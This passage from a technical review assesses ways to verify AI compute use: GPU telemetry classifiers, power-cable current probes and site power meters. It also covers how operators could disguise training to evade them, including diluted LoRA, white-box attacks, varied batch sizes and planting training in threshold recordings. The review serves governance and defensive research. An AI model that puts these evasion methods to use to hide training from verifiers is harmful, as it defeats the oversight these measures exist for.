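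Memory use might help to distinguish LoRA from full fine-tuning, since LoRA stores far less optimiser data, but this cannot be tested with the corpus labels. The sample of ordinary LoRA is also small, at 42 of the 446 undisguised training runs.

The listed workloads also include no reinforcement learning, so the results do not show how the classifier would label a training job that spends much of its time generating text.

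### How many alarms would be right

Suppose a provider applies the classifier to 10,000 workloads, of which 100 are the training it is meant to detect and 9,900 involve no training. At the pooled rates, it would detect about 99 of the 100 and wrongly flag 3.06% of the 9,900, or about 303. About a quarter of its alarms (99 of 402) would be correct. In Rahman and Tajdari's test, 97.4% of alarms were correct because training made up 62% of the runs.

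This example treats a rate for 30-second windows as if it applied to whole workloads. A day contains 2,880 such windows, so if errors were random, a GPU doing only inference would trigger about 88 false alarms a day. An operator could remove nearly all of them by flagging a GPU only when most windows in an hour look like training. But accuracy stayed between 98.2% and 99.0% when Rahman and Tajdari lengthened the window from 15 seconds to two minutes. If the errors were mostly noise, longer windows should have reduced them more. It is more likely that some workloads resemble training for as long as they run, in which case a few innocent customers would be flagged repeatedly and most would never be flagged.

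The example also assumes that nobody else is training. On a real cloud, many customers fine-tune models legally. If 1,000 of the other 9,900 workloads were permitted training, the classifier would correctly identify about 989 of them as training, and only 99 of roughly 1,360 alarms, or 7%, would be for the runs the provider wanted to find. A better classifier of the same kind would not help much, because most of the unwanted alarms would come from permitted training that it had correctly identified as training.

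The results improve if the provider narrows the search first. Suppose it uses account records to find 200 large workloads that customers declared as inference, and half of those declarations are false. The classifier would find about 99 of the 100 hidden training runs and wrongly flag about three of the 100 real inference workloads. Telemetry is therefore much more useful for checking a specific claim by a large customer than for searching a whole cloud.

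A narrow search also limits how much the telemetry reveals about a company. Memory use gives a rough idea of a model's size, and a year of readings would show when the company started and stopped its training runs.

### Five rounds of evasion

Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier against disguised training in five rounds. In each round they developed new evasion strategies, ran them against the existing classifier, and fitted a new version that included the new examples. The resulting 20 families of strategies range from manipulating how busy the GPU appears to imitating other kinds of work. In the fifth round, the evader could examine the internal workings of the previous round's classifier ("white-box" access).

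When the training data included examples of a strategy, the classifier detected that strategy every time. Detecting a new strategy is a harder test, so the classifier was also tested on families of strategies withheld from the training data, one family at a time.

| Round | Class of evasion | Detected by the previous round's classifier | Detected after refitting, with the strategy withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
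| 1 | Manipulating utilisation | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Reducing memory use; imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Presenting training as inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined strategies on one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Strategies using several GPUs | 71–100% | At least 99.6% |
| 5 | White-box strategies | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Average accuracy on a withheld family was 95.2% across the 18 families that did not use white-box access, and 92.2% with the two white-box families included. Gargiulo and Kulp give 98.2% for this test, but that is the accuracy on the pooled corpus.

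These averages count every family equally, whereas an evader would choose the one most likely to succeed. The classifier detected five of the 20 withheld families less than 90% of the time. One of the five, from the first round, required no knowledge of the classifier and was detected only 59% of the time. The classifier detected the white-box version of full fine-tuning 87% of the time and the LoRA version 43%. LoRA is also the form of training most likely to appeal to somebody with few chips, and account records are weakest for these users as well.

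Detection was much better when training used several GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the traffic that the chips must exchange, and say the classifier learned to recognise it on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in a server. But none of the nine counters measures NVLink, so the classifier can only have picked up indirect effects, such as changes in power or utilisation while the chips exchange data. Those effects may still be enough to detect frontier training, which always uses many chips. However, these tests used at most eight GPUs in one server, and communication between thousands of servers follows different patterns.

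How much the white-box result matters in practice depends on who will know how the classifier works. Rahman and Tajdari call white-box access a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. A regulator checking domestic companies might well keep its classifier secret. Under a treaty that would be harder, since each side would want to inspect the software used to check whether it is cheating. Rahman and Tajdari have also released their classifier and invited others to attack it. For a treaty, then, the 43–87% range is a better guide than the 95% average.

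Refitting the classifier can restore detection only if the verifier learns about the new strategy. In the experiments, the same people built the attacks and the classifier, so each round gave the defender labelled examples that a real evader would not provide. Rahman and Tajdari expect white-box attacks to become less effective once the classifier has learned from a few, but they ran only one white-box round and say more are needed to test this. A verifier could instead record only the permitted work and flag anything unlike it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tested this approach with an external probe.

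### The energy argument

Rahman and Tajdari think the defender has a physical advantage. By the 6ND and 2ND rules, training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as inference on it, and they argue that it therefore takes three times as much energy. An evader can move the energy use to another time or another chip, or train less, but cannot update the weights without the backward pass. They also cite measurements from Microsoft's cloud in which inference drew less power than training.

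The three-to-one ratio holds only for a fixed number of tokens, and an operator usually does not know that number. With LoRA, the ratio falls to about two to one.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that the energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, most of which a machine's operator can influence. In the paper's measurements on A100 GPUs, power draw alone placed only a weak limit on the amount of hidden computation.

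The classifier's success is not strong evidence for the energy argument either. In the two-stage version, the stage that separates training from inference does not use absolute power levels. In the third round, Rahman and Tajdari added both a measure of cumulative energy and a measure of the relationship between power and memory use, so the improvement cannot be credited to energy alone. They expect energy features to become more important in later rounds, but they describe this as speculative.

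A small experiment by the same researchers better supports a related point, that disguising a workload can leave traces outside the GPU's own readings. They connected a desktop computer to a smart plug and compared its power draw at the wall with the GPU's reported power during 49 workloads. In ordinary AI and scientific work, the wall reading was 68 to 80 watts higher. With some evasion strategies, the gap grew to 180 to 230 watts because the main processor was working much harder. The plug recorded this extra power use, which the GPU counters missed. A data centre operator could make the same comparison with a meter on each server or rack.

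Disguising training also slows it down. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguise strategies of their own and found that they cut training throughput by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary full fine-tuning of the same model. At frontier scale this would be a serious deterrent, because a 69% cut would turn a 90-day run into one of about 290 days, or require more than three times as many chips to finish on time. But the three GPU-hour safety-removal fine-tune from the last section would grow to only about ten GPU-hours. At two dollars per GPU-hour, its cost would rise from $6 to about $20, which would be much less of a deterrent.

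### Whether the readings are genuine

All these results assume that the monitor receives true readings. A cloud company checking a tenant can usually rely on that, but an outside verifier checking an operator cannot. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator could replay old readings from permitted work while training a model. No improvement to the classifier would help against that.

Rahman and Tajdari list three guarantees that the hardware would have to provide in this setting:

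- The monitor must be able to read the counters by a route that the operator cannot alter.
- A key built into the hardware must sign the readings, with protection against replaying old ones.
- The machine must verify the monitoring software when it starts, so that nobody can substitute a version that labels everything as inference.

Their threat model also requires that the operator cannot switch off the monitoring. Kimpson and colleagues state that tamper-resistant ways to read the counters do not yet exist, nor does monitoring firmware whose identity can be verified. So a cloud company could try the classifier on its tenants today, but a government could not yet rely on it to inspect a lab's own data centre.

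### More detailed counters

A verifier could also collect more information from each GPU. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses counters for individual kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs one after another. Rahman and Tajdari report that the system reads 24 such counters and identifies inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy, but makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long. It relies on a profiling tool that Nvidia designed for debugging, and running that tool continuously on a commercial cloud would be impractical.

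The accuracy figures are not directly comparable with the 98.2%, because Wave checks the size of a model running inference and does not test for training. The system's code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, contains tests of whether the model is as large as somebody claims, or larger than a limit allows. To check a claimed minimum size, the software searches for a smaller model that could have produced the same readings, and rejects the claim if it finds one. This could reveal that a customer who paid for a large model was getting answers from a small one.

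The overhead may matter less for an occasional check. In the minimum-size test, the model generates only two tokens, so a verifier might inspect a short sample of the work and let the rest run at full speed. The verifier would still have to know that the sample was typical and the counters were genuine.

### Timing tests for untrusted machines

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, by Monfared, Ganji, Holcomb and Tajik, describes a test that doesn't use the counters and is meant for machines where neither the host nor the GPU can be trusted. A challenger sends the GPU a task, checks the answer and measures how long it took. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer should arrive late.

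Three of the tests use computation. In the first, the GPU searches for an input that produces a particular kind of output from a hash function, which scrambles data unpredictably. The search time depends on luck, so the challenger needs many answers to estimate how busy the chip is. The second is a long chain of calculations, each using the previous result, so its timing varies much less. The third uses large matrix multiplications, which compete for the parts of the chip that language models use most. In the experiments, running a language model alongside the tests delayed the answers, and larger models generally caused longer delays.

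The fourth test checks what is in the GPU's memory. The challenger fills a large part of it with random data and, at unpredictable times, asks for a calculation that needs all of that data. With 60 gigabytes of data on an H100, moving the data to the host's memory delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds, which made it easy to tell whether the data had stayed on the GPU. When a language model with 72 billion parameters ran on the same GPU, the memory could not hold both the model and the data, and the delay became visible.

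The memory test could help a verifier check that a GPU declared idle is not running a large model, but on an 80-gigabyte H100 the random data would leave only about 20 gigabytes for useful work. That might still be enough for a small training job, so even a correct, on-time answer would not rule out training. The other three tests leave more memory free but use extra power and slow down legitimate work throughout the monitoring period. The memory test has little effect on speed because the GPU has to answer only occasionally.

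The experiments with competing workloads used language models performing inference, so they show that the timings can reveal whether a GPU is in use, but not whether it is training. Monfared and colleagues also set no formal alarm thresholds and did not measure false-positive or false-negative rates, so their results cannot yet be compared with those of the telemetry classifier.

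## A current probe on a single GPU

A government inspecting a lab's own data centre cannot rely on counters that pass through the lab's software. Chip companies could build in stronger protection, but Baker and colleagues doubt that it would be trustworthy soon. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading chip companies' security features, and hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, so a fix could mean replacing millions of chips. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the checking hardware separate from the hardware that runs the workload.

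A sensor on the GPU's power supply is one such device. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a verifier could add sensors like this to existing data centres and physically protect them from tampering. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, lists measurements of power, heat and network traffic among the ways to monitor AI chips.

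The method works because the current a GPU draws depends on what it is doing. Every operation switches transistors, which draws current, and the current falls when the arithmetic units wait for data from memory. The current creates a magnetic field around the power cable. A Rogowski coil, a flexible loop of wound wire that closes around the cable, produces a voltage proportional to how fast the current is changing, and the probe's electronics convert this voltage into a record of the current. The verifier does not have to cut the cable or install any software.

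A coil like this cannot measure a steady current. The probe in the two main experiments responds only to fluctuations faster than about 34 per second, so it records the pattern of the work but not the total energy used. A verifier that wanted an upper limit on the amount of computation would also need a power meter.

### Recognising training from the current

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe to the power cable of one H200, a data-centre GPU, and took ten million readings a second. They ran 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters in four ways: inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and training with gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients from several small batches before each update. They made ten five-second recordings of each combination, reloading the model each time. They also made 250 recordings of 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting, copying memory and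 sitting idle, for a total of 930 recordings.

They reduced each recording to 30 numbers. Most describe how the signal is spread across fast and slow fluctuations, and the others describe how the current rises and falls over the five seconds. None depends on the absolute size of the current. As in the telemetry study, one random forest separated AI from other work and a second separated training from inference. Together, the two forests classified 97% of recordings correctly when tested on models left out of their training data. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

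The optimiser update, which inference lacks, was the clearest sign of training. The forward and backward passes consist mainly of large matrix multiplications, which keep the current high and fairly level. The update does little arithmetic on each weight but moves a lot of data, so Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit it. During the update, the current dips briefly and the remaining fluctuations are mostly slow.

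A verifier would not need especially fast equipment to find this pattern. Almost all of the signal consisted of fluctuations slower than 20,000 per second. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy fell only to 95%.

The test used the same batch size and text length for training and inference on each model, so the classifier could not use either to tell them apart. However, the test was simpler than real use. During inference, the models only processed batches of text and never generated answers, although generating answers is most of what a chatbot service does. The workloads also ran in a continuous loop, whereas demand on a real service rises and falls.

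Every training recording also contained at least one complete optimiser update. Real jobs may go much longer between updates. In the reinforcement learning run described earlier, a typical step took 462 seconds, so most five-second recordings of it would contain no update. A verifier would have to record for several minutes to have a good chance of capturing one.

All the training in this study was fine-tuning of existing models, and the classifier put it all in one class. Pretraining would probably also be recognisable as training, because its steps use the same operations as full fine-tuning. For the same reason, it would be very hard to distinguish the two from the GPU's current draw.

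### Disguised training

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of disguised training. One disguise broke up the optimiser update, one slowed the work down, and two mixed training with inference, one of them using LoRA. The table gives detection rates as 95% intervals across the 17 models.

| Disguise | Classifier fitted to ordinary work only | Classifier also fitted to the other three disguises |
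|---|---|---|
| Broken-up optimiser update | 100% | 100% |
| Slowed training | 74–92% | 100% |
| Training diluted with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| LoRA diluted with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| Diluted LoRA, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

Diluted LoRA was hard to detect because the optimiser update took up only about 1% of the recording. The 30 numbers summarise all five seconds, so such a short event hardly changes them. The added rule searches the recording for one brief, deep dip with the slow fluctuations typical of an update.

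The 98% figure warrants some caution because Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule to catch this particular disguise. They also set its sensitivity so that none of their ordinary inference or non-AI recordings would trigger it. When they set the sensitivity on some recordings and tested it on others, the rule did add some false alarms. An operator who knew the rule would try to make the dip shallower or spread it out, and Gargiulo and Kulp did not test how much that would slow training. Even without that change, diluted LoRA cut training throughput by 34% to 69% on the four models with published figures.

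Fitting a classifier to disguises can also make it worse at recognising permitted work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Tom Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published recordings and tested them on new ones. The version fitted to disguised training flagged every recording of a small model reading prompts. The version without those examples flagged only 2.4% of these recordings, but completely missed one training run that shared the GPU with inference. The rebuilt classifier was less accurate than the original on Gargiulo and Kulp's own data (91% against 97%), so differences in measurement may partly explain these results. But a verifier moving a classifier to a new site would have the same problem, and could not know beforehand which kind of error to expect.

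### Checking declared work instead

Kimpson's own method checks whether a GPU is doing the work its operator declared, rather than whether it is training. Scher and Thiergart had proposed this idea, with inspectors recording the permitted work on the operator's chips and then looking for later activity that differs from it. The verifier does not have to anticipate every disguise, and training is harder to hide because it must look like the declared work, not merely unlike training. But the operator has to declare everything the GPU will do.

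Kimpson tested this on an H200 with the same type of probe, taking about 200,000 readings a second. The 23.4 hours of recordings covered a small language model (168 million parameters) and some non-AI work. The declared work was generating tokens, reading prompts and sitting idle.

A one-class model learns only from examples of permitted work. Kimpson used an isolation forest of 500 decision trees that split the data at random. Separating an unusual five-second window from the rest usually takes fewer splits than separating a typical one, so the number of splits determines a score, s, for how unusual each window is.

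The verifier flags a window when its score, s, exceeds a threshold, τ. Kimpson set τ at the score exceeded by 5% of the windows in separate recordings of declared work. For continuous monitoring, the software scored overlapping windows once a second and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows scored above τ.

The model flagged at least 99.9% of windows containing hidden training, although it had never been given an example of training. The five ways of hiding it included alternating it with inference, running both on the GPU at once, and changing its timing or power limit. In the continuous test, where training alternated with inference, the monitor detected all 188 complete episodes, which lasted from five seconds to four minutes. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began. For the others, the median delay before an alarm was 3.0 seconds.

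The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm occurred, so the test mostly measured the false-alarm rate of an idle GPU. The GPU spent only 28 minutes generating tokens and no time reading prompts. The monitor raised no alarms during token generation, but over so short a period the true rate could still be as high as six an hour. Even at the idle rate of one every 8.35 hours, 10,000 GPUs would produce nearly 29,000 false alarms a day. An inspector would have to combine readings from many chips or ignore all but the longest alarms.

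A conventional classifier also detected all 188 episodes when Kimpson fitted it to examples of training on the same GPU. The advantage of the declared-work check is therefore that the verifier does not need those examples.

The detector's margin was also thin. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and undeclared ones between 0.66 and 0.71, with the threshold at 0.629. In the hardest case, with training and inference sharing the GPU without pausing, the lowest score was 0.658. None of the disguises was tuned to the detector, and Kimpson did not test diluted LoRA. An operator with a copy of the detector's model could keep adjusting its training until the score fell below the threshold, so the 99.9% figure can't be assumed to hold against a determined state.

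The recordings of declared work also need to cover more than one day. A model built from a few minutes of token generation flagged 29% of the same work on other days. The full model, built from several sessions, flagged five of 850 windows. A commercial operator serves many AI models under changing demand, and Kimpson did not measure how many more recordings that would require.

### Loud and silent failure

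The check depends on two sets of recordings. The model learns what declared work looks like from the fitting set, and the threshold set determines how unusual a window must be before the monitor flags it. Kimpson left work out of these sets, or added training to them, to see whether a verifier would notice the mistake. In a loud failure, the monitor raises alarms during permitted work, so the verifier knows something is wrong. In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training but, like a working monitor, raises no alarms during permitted work.

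| Recordings used | Hidden training | Declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All declared work in the fitting set | All 188 episodes detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours | None |
| Token generation only, in both sets | An alarm already on at the start of 164 of the 188 episodes | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Token generation in the fitting set; token generation and idle in the threshold set | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms | Silent |
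| A little training added to the threshold set | No windows flagged in the hardest case | Fewer flags than before | Silent |
| A little training added to the fitting set | No full fine-tuning flagged; all LoRA flagged | Fewer flags than before | Silent |

In the third row, the model gave idle windows very high scores because its training set contained none. Those windows were in the threshold set, so they raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786. Hidden training and idle both scored below that, so nothing triggered an alarm. An honest inspector could make this mistake by forgetting to put one recording in both sets.

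An operator could cause the last two failures deliberately by running training while inspectors thought they were recording inference. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of threshold recordings was enough to hide the hardest case completely. Adding about four minutes to the 57-minute fitting set hid full fine-tuning.

A verifier therefore has to run known training from time to time and check that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all the ordinary training Kimpson gave it, whereas the one in the third row flagged 0.17%, so a single test would have exposed the fault. But after the 90 seconds of training raised the threshold, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training while missing the hidden run. So the test must use training that resembles declared work about as closely as an evader's would, and the verifier still has to anticipate how training might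 be disguised.

Inspectors also have to be sure that nothing else is running when they make the original recordings. Kimpson compares this with checking nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is proving that the template came from a real warhead. A current probe cannot show by itself that no other workload is running, so inspectors would need to control the software during the recording or get evidence from another source.

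The last row of the table matters even when nobody cheats, because a lab that is allowed to fine-tune models would declare that work and the verifier would have to include it in the fitting set. Unauthorised full fine-tuning could then pass as declared work. The monitor still flagged LoRA, which suggests that a current probe can distinguish some training methods from others, but the evidence is one exploratory test on one small model.

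### What an alarm means

An alarm from this monitor indicates undeclared work, which may or may not be training. Non-AI work that the operator had not declared kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. The monitor also flagged a run that did all the training calculations but discarded every update, so the model learned nothing. The score does not help distinguish these cases, because hidden training, open training and non-AI work all scored in the same narrow range.

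Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to questions rather than directly to an accusation. The operator might have changed a serving program, repaired a machine or forgotten to declare a test. A verifier could run a conventional classifier on the flagged windows to decide which to investigate first. In Kimpson's test, that classifier raised no alarms on non-AI work.

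Neither experiment shows how to monitor a large cluster. The H200 card used in both has its own power cable, but many training clusters use GPU modules that draw power through a shared circuit board, leaving no separate cable to clamp. A verifier would have to build sensors into the servers or measure several GPUs at once, which Kimpson did not test. Gargiulo and Kulp think the regulator would probably also need to monitor the probes continuously on site.

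### What the probe could reveal

Security researchers studied these signals as a way to steal secrets before anyone proposed using them for inspections. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, placed a three-dollar magnetic sensor beside a GPU's power cable and took 47,000 readings a second. The current dropped briefly between operations, so they could divide the signal into steps and identify each one. They recovered the exact sequence of layers in 40 of 64 test networks. These were mostly image-recognition networks, much smaller than today's language models. The method worked best when the researchers had practised on the same type of GPU.

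Maia and colleagues found that the signal depended on the kind of operation and hardly at all on the numbers being processed. That protects the weights and customers' text, but it also means the probe would be little help to a verifier trying to recognise a safety-removal run.

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used more sensitive equipment to recover weights from a two-layer network. They placed a probe beside the chip and sampled at 2,000 times Gargiulo and Kulp's rate. Frontier models are far larger, and Adnan Siraj Rakin, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, wrote on the blog Computer Architecture Today in April 2026 that no existing attack of this type can reliably recover weights at the scale of billions.

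The text a model processes may be more exposed than its weights, because anyone who could tell which parts of a mixture-of-experts model were active might guess the tokens it was processing. *Gabriel Kulp*, a project page from the research training programme MATS, describes plans to study such leaks with one sensor on the power supply and another near the chip. Kulp also co-authored the 97% study, and the two kinds of work need much the same equipment.

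Slower sampling would make weights harder to steal but would not keep a model's design secret. The 38,000 readings a second that were enough to recognise training are not far below the 47,000 that Maia and colleagues used to reconstruct networks. Even very slow readings can help identify a model when the possible models are known. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) took only seven power and temperature readings a second from the GPU's own sensors and could tell which of four families a language model belonged to with 89% average accuracy.

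Removing the probe might not protect a company from a determined spy. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) reconstructed model designs from the radio signals of five consumer GPUs, from up to six metres away. A verifier's probe would still add to the risk by giving a rival government months of clean signal from a known machine.

The best protection would be to limit what leaves the device. Baker and colleagues suggest that a test on confidential models could return only "pass" or "fail", and a sealed probe could do the same by analysing the current inside the device and deleting the recording. At Kimpson's sampling rate, a day of raw data from one GPU takes up about 35 gigabytes, while a day of yes-or-no results, one per second, takes up about 11 kilobytes. The operator would have to inspect the device to check that it stored nothing else, and the verifier would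 have to inspect it to check that it could not be fooled.

The device could not delete every recording immediately, because the two sides might disagree about an alarm. The operator would want to see the recording that triggered it, and the verifier might need the same recording to show that the alarm was genuine. The device could keep a short encrypted copy that opens only with both sides' consent. An operator could also hide its model's design by running other work in the background, which Maia and colleagues found effective. But the background work would also obscure hidden training, and it would set off the alarm unless the operator declared it.

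## A power meter on a whole data centre

A verifier could put a single meter on the power supply to a rack, a row or a whole building instead of clamping a probe to every GPU. Kimpson and colleagues designed a detector for such a meter in October 2026. They assume that the verifier owns the meter, while the operator controls everything behind it and knows exactly how the detector works.

The detector was tested only on simulated power readings, for lack of outside measurements of a large training run. All the detection rates below therefore depend on how closely the simulation resembles a real data centre.

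### Why training has a rhythm

A large training run draws less power whenever its chips pause to pool their gradients, because their arithmetic units are then mostly idle. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 megawatts while communicating.

The time between dips is roughly the time one step takes. Suppose 4,000 H100s at 40% utilisation train a 70-billion-parameter model on four million tokens per step. By the 6ND rule, each step takes

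6 × 70 billion × 4 million ÷ (4,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.05 seconds.

With 1,000 chips, the same step would take about 4.2 seconds. A rhythm of about one step a second is therefore plausible for a large run, but ordinary choices about the cluster and the batch can make it several times slower.

The rhythm stands out at the meter because the chips' power use rises and falls in sync. If power use dips on 10,000 GPUs at once, the total dip is 10,000 times that of one GPU. If the GPUs fluctuate independently, most of the fluctuations cancel and the total fluctuation is only about 100 times that of one GPU. A GPU training alone has no other chips to wait for, and Kimpson and colleagues found that power on a single A100 varied by only about 0.4% with each step.

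Inference is closer to the independent case, because separate servers do not wait for each other. Kimpson and colleagues therefore model its power draw as random fluctuations with no steady rhythm, plus short bursts when a server processes a new prompt. They made the fluctuations large to give the detector a hard test, but did not check this part of the model against measurements.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

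The training part of the model comes from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), a study of how AI data centres could disturb the electricity grid. Each run has a base frequency of 0.5 to 1.5 cycles per second, and step length varies randomly by about 10%. Power is high for 55–80% of each step and then falls by 30% on average.

One large job, either training or inference, accounts for 90% of the simulated AI load, and the detector has to identify which it is. In both cases, eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the other 10%, so the detector also has to ignore their weaker rhythms in power draw.

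Kimpson and colleagues added a slow drift to the large run's rhythm. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating GPU or congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds to hours. A detector that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency can then lose the signal.

Their detector follows the rhythm as it moves, using a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research called Viterbi tracking:

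1. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, it measures the strength of the fluctuations at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It divides each strength by the median for that frame and takes the logarithm, which gives the contrast.
3. It chooses one frequency per frame so as to collect as much contrast as possible without jumping around. Each move to a neighbouring frequency costs 1, so a move is worthwhile only if it leads to a signal about 2.7 times as strong.
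4. It averages the result over the frames:

V = (total contrast − total cost of moves) ÷ 36.

Random noise also has a best path, so the verifier needs a threshold for V. Kimpson and colleagues simulated windows in which the large job was inference and set the threshold at about 0.91, a score that only 1% of those windows exceeded. In one example, an inference window scored 0.73.

When the operator did not try to hide the training, the tracker detected every run with a steady or moderately drifting rhythm, and 96% of runs with the largest drift tested. A simpler detector that looked for a fixed frequency found 98% of steady runs but only 23% of runs with moderate drift.

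These results require a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, or with one-second averages, detection fell to about a third. A one-second average can cover a whole training step, so it combines the peak and the dip. A meter that filters out fast fluctuations before sampling, as many do, would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the full range of rhythms.

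### The price of hiding

Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways of disguising the rhythm at various strengths. The tracker detected at least 95% of windows in 43 of the 46 settings. One disguise, random pauses between steps, hid at most 24% of windows, at a setting that made training take more than two and a half times as long.

The most effective disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step. The chips stay busy and process text as fast as before, but the model learns less from it because, beyond a certain batch size, doubling the batch no longer doubles the progress per step. Kimpson and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million parameters to measure how much extra compute this takes. One version of the disguise hid 55% of five-minute windows and needed 267% more compute to reach the same loss (the model's average prediction error). Another hid 73% and needed 93% more,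 or 81% after they tuned the training settings for it.

An evader would choose the second version because it is cheaper and harder to detect. Using 93% more compute would add about $40 million to the 90-day rental of 10,000 H100s priced earlier at $43 million, which a state might accept. The cost could be quite different at frontier scale, since the test model was thousands of times smaller than a frontier model.

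A real run lasts much longer than five minutes, so the verifier can combine weak evidence from many windows. Kimpson and colleagues compared each window with 5,000 simulated inference windows and calculated p, roughly the share of those that scored at least as high. They multiplied the values of 1/(2√p) for successive windows and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. A window in the top 1% multiplies the product by 5, while an average one multiplies it by about 0.7. Five top-1% windows in a row would trigger an alarm after 25 minutes.

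With this test, the verifier caught 44% of the best-hidden runs within an hour and 87% within a day, at a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day-long run. In nearly all of the 13% it missed, the evidence was not growing on average, so watching for longer would not have helped.

### Pretraining or fine-tuning?

The tracker has no separate class for fine-tuning, but Ko and Zhu assumed different power patterns for the two stages.

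| Assumption | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles per second | 0.5–1.5 | 0.3–0.7 |
| Share of each cycle at high power | 55–80% | 70–90% |
| Average fall in power during a dip | 30% | 80% |

The rhythms of fine-tuning and pretraining overlap between 0.5 and 0.7 cycles per second. Ko and Zhu treat every value in each range as equally likely, so half of fine-tuning runs and a fifth of pretraining runs would fall in the overlap. If the two kinds of run were equally common, a verifier could label all runs below 0.7 cycles per second fine-tuning and all others pretraining, and be right 90% of the time.

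The depth of the dips would separate them almost perfectly, because the assumed depths vary by only a few percentage points from run to run. But a site meter records the dip in megawatts, not as a share of the job's power. An 80% dip in a job that uses three-eighths of the site's AI power looks the same as a 30% dip in a job that uses all of it. The verifier would have to learn the size of the job from another source, such as the operator's scheduling records.

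The assumptions themselves are also open to doubt. Ko and Zhu had no public measurements from the newest data centres, so they based their values on studies of GPUs and servers and on reports of grid oscillations near one cycle per second. Jensen and colleagues report that large training clusters can shed 80–95% of their load within a fraction of a second, a drop at least as deep as those Ko and Zhu assumed for fine-tuning.

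Some measured cycles are also much slower. Jensen and colleagues tested their equipment with a published rack trace in which the largest dips came about every 22 seconds. *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) describes a GPU training trace with a cycle of about 20 seconds. Both cycles are longer than the tracker's 16-second frames. The verifier might still detect such a run from smaller, faster dips, but otherwise it would need longer frames and a lower frequency range.

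Measurements of fine-tuning raise similar problems. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded the power of 1,788 fine-tuning runs ten times a second, with four GPUs in each run of the main collection. The traces show a repeating cycle, but its length changes with the model, batch size, text length and GPU type.

Their fitted energy formula shows how much the rhythm can vary. For QLoRA, a form of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights to four bits, each step on H200 GPUs used about 2,176 joules plus 4.5 joules for every 10¹² FLOP. At the default settings, a step processes at least 32,768 tokens. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 4ND rule puts such a step at 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which takes about 9,900 joules. Four H200s can draw at most 2,800 watts, so each step lasts at least 3.5 seconds. The power draw therefore completes fewer than 0.29 cycles per second, which is below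 Ko and Zhu's range for fine-tuning.

By the same calculation, a step could take as little as one second for a one-billion-parameter model, which is in the middle of the pretraining range. For a 70-billion-parameter model, it would take at least 15 seconds. More GPUs would shorten all these times. The rhythm therefore depends on the sizes of the model, batch and cluster, and a developer can choose similar sizes for both stages.

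The measured dips in power don't identify fine-tuning either. In Wang and colleagues' traces, the large regular dips came when the software saved a checkpoint, by default every four steps, and pretraining runs save checkpoints too. Full fine-tuning and LoRA had similar power levels and step times, although saving took less time with LoRA.

Ko and Zhu also expect power to be nearly constant late in fine-tuning, because developers lower the learning rate. This explanation is doubtful, since the learning rate changes the size of each update but not the amount of arithmetic. If power did stay constant for some other reason, the tracker would have no rhythm to follow.

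Wang and colleagues recorded no pretraining, so their data cannot show directly how the two stages differ. The *Dataset of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, from the US national laboratory NLR, includes measured training and inference jobs on different numbers of servers. It could be a better test of the detector, although its whole-facility profiles are modelled.

For now, a run's duration is a better clue than the shape of its power curve. A repeating power pattern that lasts for weeks across most of a site is more likely to come from pretraining, though it could come from a very large fine-tune. The safety-removal run described earlier, on sixteen H100s for eleven minutes, would draw about 21 kilowatts. That is 0.02% of the load in a 100-megawatt data centre, and the detector is designed to filter out much larger jobs.

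### How much compute could stay hidden

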